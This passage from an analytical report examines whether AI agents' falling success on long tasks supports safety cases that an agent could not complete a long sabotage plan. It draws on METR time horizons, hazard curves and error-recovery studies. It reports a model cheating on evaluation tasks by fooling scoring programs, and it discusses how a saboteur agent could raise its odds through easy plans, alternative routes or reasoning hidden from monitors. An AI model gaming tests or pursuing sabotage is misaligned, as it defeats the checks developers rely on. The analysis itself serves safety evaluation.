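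GPT-5.5 did much better on the long chains of *APIFlow-Bench* than the product rule predicts, and the same gap appears when the results of all 19 models are pooled. Wan and colleagues multiplied the success rates on single subtasks separately for each model and each simulated environment, so that differences between models or environments could not create a false gap. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual success rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

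That result corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.5% per subtask if failures are spread evenly over the 20 subtasks, while the prediction implies about 4.3%. Some of the difference comes from the lenient grading of intermediate subtasks, so the true failure rate may be higher than 1.5%. But the agreement on short chains could also mislead a tester, who would have found nothing wrong with the independence assumption after checking it on pairs of steps.

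*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The survey's alternative, which resembles the nine-in-ten example, is an agent whose runs either go fine or derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

### Multiplying the right numbers

There is a version of the product rule that holds whatever the dependence. Wang and colleagues write it with the hazard rate λ, the chance of failing at a given step if the run has not failed before it:

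P = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Evidence from real agents suggests that the overall error rate, which is the number of wrong steps across all runs divided by the total number of steps, overstates the chance of error at a step when all earlier steps have succeeded.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them in software engineering and computer use. A step that followed a wrong step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as one that followed a correct step. Suppose an agent errs 4% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. Over a long run, about 7.4% of its steps are wrong. With that error rate, the product rule gives a 100-step plan a 0.05% chance of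 success, which is below the 0.1% threshold. But the chance of completing all 100 steps without an error depends only on the 4% rate, and it is 1.7%, more than thirty times higher.

Some of the pattern Rahman and colleagues found may come from hard tasks, where an agent makes several errors in a row without one causing the next. For the arithmetic this makes little difference, since either explanation means that the overall rate overstates how often a run that is going well will go wrong. (Agents also repair some errors, which raises success further and needs its own formula, in the section on recovery.)

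### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one common misuse of this multiplication the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many stages that an outcome requires, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

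Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable. A later wiki entry, *multiple stage fallacy*, identifies the error more precisely as giving each remaining stage only a 50% chance *in a world where Trump had already passed four*. A candidate who gets that far probably has more support than the forecaster believed, which makes the later stages easier too. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier successes tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

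Tests of isolated steps probably underestimate an agent's chance of continuing a sabotage plan that has gone well so far. An agent that has completed 80 steps of a 100-step plan has probably understood the systems it is working in and found the access it needs. It is therefore likely to have a better chance of getting step 81 right than an average agent that starts at that step.

Yudkowsky names two further errors. One is treating a stage as necessary when the plan could succeed by another route. If an agent has two independent ways of completing a step and each works 90% of the time, it will complete the step 99% of the time. The other is favouring middling probabilities. Someone who gives no stage more than 80% will put a ten-stage plan below 11%, and a sceptic can lower the figure further by listing more stages. In a safety case, the developer usually wants to release the model, so it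 is tempted to keep splitting the plan into more stages.

Splitting a stage can also serve as a check on the estimates. If an analyst gives a stage a 90% chance of success and then divides it into two equal halves, each half should get about 95%, so that the product stays the same. If the product falls every time the list gets more detailed, the analyst is assigning probabilities out of habit. Error rates measured in tests are less prone to this problem than guesses, but calculations that use them can still leave out alternative routes and earlier successes.

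Yudkowsky's advice was to avoid this style of reasoning, which seems too strong. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and the errors lie in the numbers people put into it. Yudkowsky's most scathing example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people for later revival) would work. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). Kaufman's probabilities had been conditional on the earlier stages going well, and Kaufman saw only one likely route to revival, so leaving out the alternatives barely changed the estimate. On the charge of motivated scepticism, Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold for signing up before building the model. Developers could likewise set their thresholds before estimating the probability of sabotage.

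Kaufman argued that writing out the steps makes people think them through and counters the tendency to underestimate what a plan involves. A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled the top forecasters using the method "all the time". This is an anecdote, but the tournament did score people's forecasts. Kaufman also conceded that conditioning on several surprising successes is really hard, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

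Kaufman's best example of success is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of visitors to its website will click, then sign up, then buy. These estimates work fairly well because the business can measure each rate among the people who reached that stage, so each rate is conditional on the earlier stages. A developer could do the same for sabotage by letting an agent attempt whole plans in a test environment and recording how often it gets each step right among the runs that reached it.

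Testing the agent on late steps would take many runs. If it failed 7% of the time at every step, only about one run in 1,300 would reach step 100. Starting the agent partway through a plan would save most of that effort, but it would then be continuing work that someone else had prepared, and its success rate might differ from that of an agent that had got there by itself.

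## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

METR's time-horizon tests measure how often agents complete software tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than a day. The tests show how success falls as tasks get longer, without anyone having to test a long plan step by step. If errors compounded at a constant rate, agents would almost never complete tasks ten times longer than those they complete half the time. The results suggest a slower decline, which raises the estimated chance that an agent could finish a long sabotage plan. But METR has very few tasks long enough to show how much slower the decline is.

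### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on the tasks it completes about half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time, and the horizon does not measure how long the agent can work unattended.

The suite METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. A program scores each result, so every task has a clear goal.

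To find the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid set of human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each agent then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, while a METR research note from March 2026 gives eight as typical. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

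METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Some sabotage plans might consist of separate short jobs that all have to go right. The horizon for long tasks would be weak evidence of whether an agent could carry out such a plan, and the agent's reliability on short tasks would matter more.

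### The figures in 2026

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, the highest estimate it had published as of March 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long those take people.

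In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model it added to this version of its chart, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

METR has since had trouble producing numerical estimates for newer models. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but reported that the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, a judgement also based on trends, earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

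OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, METR's estimate of its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A buyer would reasonably count cheating as failure, but it is less clear how a safety case should count it. A saboteur has no reason to follow the rules, yet fooling a scoring program doesn't prove that the agent could have done the work.

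Models have much shorter horizons in tests that don't let them write out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Anthropic's February figures for Opus 4.6 on mathematics were 2.4 to 3.3 minutes. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, but a rise of this size weakens the argument that a model would have to write down its plans where a monitor could read them.

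METR published a new set of tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

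This is some evidence for the inability argument if sabotage needs the same kind of judgement. But designing a useful evaluation is a hard research problem, and an agent may be able to corrupt a dataset without research taste.

### Three curves

The three main proposals for how success falls with task length can all be written in terms of the 50% horizon. Let *t* be the time a task takes a human, *T* the agent's 50% horizon, and *P* the agent's chance of success.

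Constant hazard: P = 2^(−t/T)

Weibull: P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Log-logistic: P = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

In the first proposal, from 2025, Ord assumed that the hazard rate per minute of human-equivalent work stays constant throughout a task, which gives the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Ord pointed out that this model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

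People fit the pattern less well. The professionals METR hired succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. The hazard rate is constant when the curve's extra parameter *k* is 1, rises when *k* is above 1, and falls when *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. When *k* is 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate one hour in.

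METR uses the log-logistic curve, whose slope β controls how sharply success falls around the horizon. METR normally estimates β separately for each agent. At β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, almost exactly the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 91% |
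| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 times | 18% | 30% | 29% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 100 times | effectively 0% | 0.002% | 1% |

On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success is about 0.1% with a constant hazard rate, about 6% on the Weibull curve and about 9% on the log-logistic curve. The Weibull estimate varies a lot even within Hamilton's range, and is only 0.4% at *k* = 0.9.

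In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant hazard rate was probably wrong. Ord was persuaded because *k*, the extra parameter in the alternative curve, was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord concluded that agents do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

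That correction greatly increases how long a plan must be before a developer can use the compounding argument to show that an agent's chance of success is below 0.1%. Under a constant hazard rate, the plan must be about 10 times as long as the agent's 50% horizon. Under the Weibull curve in the table, it must be about 46 times as long, and under the log-logistic about 1,000 times. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, these lengths are about three working weeks, fourteen working weeks and six working years.

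### Why the data cannot settle the tail

METR's longest task takes less than 30 hours, or about 2.5 times the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6. At that length, the Weibull and log-logistic curves in the table are one percentage point apart. At a hundred times the horizon, they differ by a factor of almost 600. The tests therefore don't reach the range where the curves diverge, which is the range a safety case would rely on.

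Weaker models provide a little data on tasks that are longer relative to their horizons. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's five longest tasks are roughly ten times as long, some a little more and some a little less. With eight runs on each task, the Weibull curve predicts two or three successes in 40 runs and the log-logistic curve predicts three or four, a difference too small to detect. A constant hazard rate predicts none, so a few successes would be evidence against it.

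Statistical comparisons across the whole suite don't clearly show which curve is best either. Ord reports that the log-logistic fitted slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. In its March note, METR tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did best, but the Weibull and several others came close.

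Success also may not fall along a single smooth curve as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian fitted flexible curves relating human time to difficulty. These were close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures, although much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

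Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. The relation could become steeper, or it could flatten again, and then an agent that can do a 30-hour task might do nearly as well on a 200-hour one. Extrapolating to several weeks of work means assuming that neither happens.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the falling hazard rate

A falling hazard rate could mean that agents recover from errors, but it isn't proof that they do. An agent that gets through the first hour may have understood the problem and learned to repair its mistakes, making it less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton similarly suggested that people's low *k* might mean that they correct errors better than AI models do.

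METR's data record whether an agent passed or failed each whole task, but not when in the run it went wrong, so they don't show that agents repair their errors. The curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if agents never repair an error.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and the hazard rate is constant within each group. The agent's chance of success halves with every 10 hours of task length on easy tasks and with every 15 minutes on hard ones. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 93% of the time if they are easy and 6% if they are hard, which averages to 50%, so its measured horizon is one hour. On ten-hour tasks, it succeeds on half of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 25%. Someone who knew only the one-hour horizon and assumed the same constant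 hazard rate for all tasks would have predicted 0.1%.

The same mechanism can produce METR's curve exactly. Let each task have its own constant hazard rate λ, and let these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, so that most tasks have low rates and a few have very high ones. The average success rate on tasks of length *t* is then

P = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

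If success falls with task length along a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, an agent that never recovers from an error would still complete 9% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon, because some of those tasks are easy for their length.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an even chance on every task would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

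Like GPT-5, other models tend to either succeed or fail every time they repeat a task. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs from 26 AI models into sets, each containing one model's repeated runs on one task, and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. That share would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right probabilities of success.

"Every time" here means six or eight runs, which is too few for a string of failures to show that the true success rate is below 0.1%. An agent that succeeds at a task 39% of the time will still fail every run in about one in 20 sets of six runs.

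Even so, in the example with easy and hard tasks, the 25% average at ten hours is wrong for both kinds. An easy ten-hour sabotage plan would succeed half the time, and a hard one would almost certainly fail. An agent choosing between plans would also look for an easy one. If a third of plans of a given length are certain to succeed, an agent with three unrelated plans has about a 70% chance of having at least one such plan.

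A developer could use the same finding in its favour by showing that the sabotage tasks resemble those the agent never completes. This would be stronger evidence than the tasks' length, but the developer would need to know what makes those tasks hard, which METR's curves do not show.

Recovery may still partly explain why the hazard rate falls, and experiments can test this directly by counting an agent's errors and repairs within a run. The human results are just as ambiguous. Ord noted in 2025 that METR's human curve pools people of different ability, which would also make it fall more slowly.

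### Horizons at 99% and 0.1%

METR reports 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones. A 99% horizon would be useful here because the compounding argument multiplies success rates on short steps.

Very high reliability is hard to measure because it takes many tasks. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs about 300 successes without a failure to establish 99% reliability. These would have to come from about 300 varied tasks of similar length, since repeating a few tasks would mostly show whether those few were easy. METR has 228 tasks covering the range from one second to 30 hours. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the marking, no agent could score above 98%, so no agent would appear to have a 99% horizon.

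Fitting a curve to the existing results gives an estimate of the 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) without the extra tests, but the estimate depends on the curve. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does, and that the data do not show which to prefer. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow much the same trend over time as the 50% and 80% horizons. That may well be right, but we can't work out how long the 99% horizon is from its trend alone.

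Measuring the length at which success falls to 0.1% would be harder still. Even on the constant-hazard curve, that length is about 120 hours for Opus 4.6. METR usually has about four people attempt a task, so timing a single task of that length would take roughly 480 hours of expert work. Supporting the claim that success has fallen to 0.1% would then require some 3,000 agent runs without a success, preferably spread over many such tasks.

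### How far modelling choices move the estimates

The 50% horizon is easier to measure than horizons at very high or very low success rates, but it depends on choices that reasonable analysts make differently. METR worked through the main ones in its March note.

The choice of tasks affects the time-horizon estimate most, and often makes it uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine. Fitting alternative curves also changed the estimates, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raising their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

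In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Occasional failures on very short tasks affect the tail of the log-logistic curve. The curve predicts near-perfect results on these tasks, so the failures make the whole fitted slope shallower. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

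The effect on a 120-hour task is larger. METR originally estimated Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons at about 12 hours and 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6 and a 20% chance of success at 120 hours. Removing the short failures raises the slope to nearly 1 and lowers that chance to 7% or 8%. A few failures on tasks that take people minutes can therefore more than double the predicted success rate on a task that takes them three weeks. This is a good reason not to trust the curve's predictions so far from its data, whether they are high or low.

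Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of experts' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are more likely than others to be overestimates, because some are rated that long only by mistake. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

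*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found errors that could have the opposite effect. METR ignores people who try a task and fail, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

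Analysts also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean when tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition, and the writer withdrew the claim that it measures the average-difficulty one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that treated guessed human times separately, and it gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own. Neither definition is cautious enough for a safety case, because a saboteur would not pick its task at random.

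A developer arguing for inability has to plan for the high end of the range, even though most of METR's adjustments lower the estimates. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 66 hours, the top of its confidence interval, even a constant hazard rate would give it a 28% chance of completing a 120-hour task. At the central estimate of 12 hours, the same formula gives 0.1%.

### Other kinds of work

All these figures are for well-specified software tasks. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that relied on the screen to carry out sabotage would be much less capable than one would expect from its software horizon, unless it could do the same thing by typing commands.

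Company data also suggest that horizons are shorter in everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons implied by those models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR horizons in this comparison are extrapolated, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the shorter internal horizons are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

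Sabotage inside an AI company would take place in that messier setting, which favours the inability argument. But staff judge ordinary research by whether the result is good enough to use, and an agent that wanted to ruin a project could skip most of the work needed to meet that standard.

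## Errors and recovery within a single run

An agent can make mistakes and still finish a job if it repairs them in time. METR's pass-or-fail results do not show how often this happens, but several research groups have counted errors and repairs within runs. They found recovery rates from 0% to 97%, and the environment explains much of that variation. Agents recover well when they get a signal that they have made a mistake and can still undo it. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they are better evidence of what recovery depends on than of how well the leading models recover.

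### The fatal error rate

The basic product rule treats every error as the end of the attempt. With the fatal error rate in place of *e*, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong would make about five errors over 100 steps, and its chance of success would depend on how many it repairs.

| Recovery rate | Fatal error rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which P falls below 0.1% |
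|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.6% | 135 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8% | 273 |
| 80% | 1% | 37% | 688 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% | 1,379 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95% | 13,813 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 99% cuts fatal errors tenfold, so it can carry out a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

A safety case that counts visible mistakes therefore measures the wrong quantity. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs 99% of its errors completes 95% of 100-step plans, while one that gets only 1% wrong and repairs none completes 37%. Someone reading the logs would see five times as many mistakes from the first agent and might well conclude that it was less dangerous. Anthropic's pilot report cited Claude Opus 4's clear errors in small programming projects, which is evidence that *e* was high. To judge the model's chance of completing a long plan, a reader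 would also need to know how many of those errors remained when it finished.

By the same formula, an agent's chance of completing 100 steps is below 0.1% only if its fatal error rate is at least 6.7% per step. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors would have to get two-thirds of its steps wrong to reach that rate, and no company would have much use for it.

A single value of *r* hides differences between errors. If one error in ten is irreversible, such as a payment to the wrong account, *r* cannot exceed 90% however skilled the agent is. Some uncorrected errors are harmless, like a misspelt comment in a program, and shouldn't count towards *e*.

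### Errors on easy steps

The simplest experiments give the model a complete plan, so it can fail only in carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant 1% error rate per turn would have had an 86% chance.

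Models that could reason before answering did far better. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words in a single turn and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly, it would make about one fatal error per 10,000 additions.

The turn-by-turn test counted one wrong turn as failure even if the model would have corrected the total later, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this measure leaves out self-correction. The single-turn test counted only the final total, so GPT-5 could correct slips in its reasoning. GPT-5's figure of one in 10,000 therefore estimates *e*(1 − *r*), while the Qwen3-32B result concerns only *e*.

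At GPT-5's rate, a 100-step plan would succeed 99% of the time. Adding numbers from a list is much easier than most of what a saboteur would have to do, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But routine steps already added very little to the risk of failure when GPT-5 came out in 2025, so a developer who wants a low value of P has to base it on the hard steps.

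### One error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues also found that error rates rose during a run. To find out why, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the next answer wrong. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a record with many wrong answers.

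The effect also appeared in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but became less accurate as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains them to get the task right more than to continue the text. Another is that they work out each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Since current agents generally reason before acting, self-conditioning on this kind of task is probably a weak basis for a safety case today.

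Self-conditioning matters a great deal once an agent can repair errors, because the agent has to fix the first error before it causes others. Results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that errors still cluster in more realistic work.

Agents' success rates can also fall much faster than the product rule predicts. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON and used it to collect more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and two simulated robot arms. For the website and operating-system tests, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always completed, then lengthened them by adding steps or joining several tasks together. Success rates dropped sharply in all four areas once tasks passed a certain length, which varied by area.

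Success rates fell most on the robot-arm tasks. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as they got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 96% on the shortest to 4% on the longest. If each of the longest tasks had been equivalent to four copies of the shortest, and failures had been independent, GPT-5-mini would have succeeded on about 74% of them.

But the robot test gave the models almost no chance to recover. They wrote the whole plan in advance as a list of arm movements, and the simulator carried it out. In one run the plan had an arm grasp a second cube while it was still holding the first, and the model never saw the result. The test shows what can happen to a long plan when *r* is close to zero, but it is weak evidence about an agent that sees the outcome of each action before choosing the next.

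Seeing the outcome of its actions is not always enough for an agent to recover from an error. In one of the website runs, the agent had to report the cost of a cancelled order. It found the right page and read the total, $365.42, but left to look at video games without reporting it. It kept leaving the page this way until it ran out of steps.

### Noticing an error and failing to repair it

That agent's mistake was in plain view for most of the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues found this to be typical of the 95 failed runs they studied, all by teams of agents. The error that ruined a run usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and another two-thirds of the run typically passed before the failure became visible.

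In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact it had not looked up or a check it had not done. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real password or file path, and the tool reported success, so an agent that trusted the report had no reason to look for the error.

Errors often persisted after they were detected. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and in 34 of those 95 runs someone responded, usually by trying again or changing the plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief, so the problem returned in a different form.

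Even this sample of failed runs shows signs of successful repairs. In 11 of 88 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the fatal error later in the run than previous human annotators had. In most of those cases, the agent had repaired the error the annotators blamed, and a different error then caused the run to fail.

Some failures had causes outside the agents. In one set of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter cut off 26, and the scaffold then usually printed a final answer that no agent had written. A developer who estimated *e* from these logs would blame the model for a problem that a small change to the scaffold might remove.

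### How often agents repair their errors

To estimate *r*, researchers have to include the runs that succeeded. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every wrong step and judged whether the agent later repaired it.

Qwen3-8B got 19.5% of its steps wrong and repaired 18.7% of those errors. About 84% of its runs contained at least one error, and it repaired every error in 14% of those runs. Including the runs that had no errors, about 28% of all runs ended with no uncorrected errors. The rate of complete repair was 18% on one benchmark and 3% on the other.

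With these values, the fatal error rate is about 16% per step. Qwen3-8B would complete a ten-step plan about 18% of the time, compared with 11% if it repaired nothing. For a model like this, recovery makes little difference and the compounding argument works well, even on fairly short plans. This result is very weak evidence about the leading models, which are far more capable. Li and Cai then trained the model to recognise its own errors and resume from them, and its average performance improved, so a low recovery rate may not be permanent.

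Another approach is to cause a fault on purpose. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) focuses on lost confirmations, a problem familiar to software engineers. An agent tells a payment service to renew a subscription, the service takes the money, and the network drops the reply. The agent sees only an error, and if it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

Sah and colleagues ran every job twice, once normally and once with the fault, and counted recovery only for jobs the agent had completed in the normal run. This separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the job.

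Two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, completed 84% of the normal runs and recovered from 47% of the faults. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, two newer commercial models, completed 79% of the normal runs. When the agent's software repeated any failed request, these newer models recovered from only 21% of the faults. Sah and colleagues then changed the simulated services to recognise and ignore repeated requests, and the same two models recovered from 97%.

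The timing of the fault mattered almost as much. If the fault occurred before the service had done anything, the two commercial models recovered 78% of the time by simply repeating the request, because repeating it was then harmless. Repetition never worked when an action was interrupted halfway through, which the researchers could test on four jobs. Checking the state of the system before trying again allowed recovery on one of those four, and it raised recovery from lost confirmations on the same jobs from 43% to 75%.

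The benchmark has only 12 test jobs, so the percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash with simple repetition is about 3% to 44%. The rule for repeating requests was also part of the scaffold, so a low score partly reflects a poor rule. But a jump from 21% to 97% with no change to the model is hard to explain by chance. So a recovery rate measured in one environment may be badly wrong for another, and a safety case would need the rate for the systems the agent could sabotage.

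Sah and colleagues count a duplicated action as a failure, which is right for payments but not for sabotage such as deleting a backup, where deleting it again doesn't change the result.

### A signal that something is wrong

An agent can repair only the errors it knows about, and models are not good at finding their own errors without help. *The Horizon Gap* cites research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have outside evidence.

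Software often gives an agent evidence that it has made an error. A compiler reports an error, a test fails, or a proof checker rejects a proof with an invalid step. The proof checker is the clearest case, because an agent can write a hundred faulty drafts of a proof and still succeed if the last one passes. Given enough time, an agent with a very high error rate per step might still finish with a proof that has no errors.

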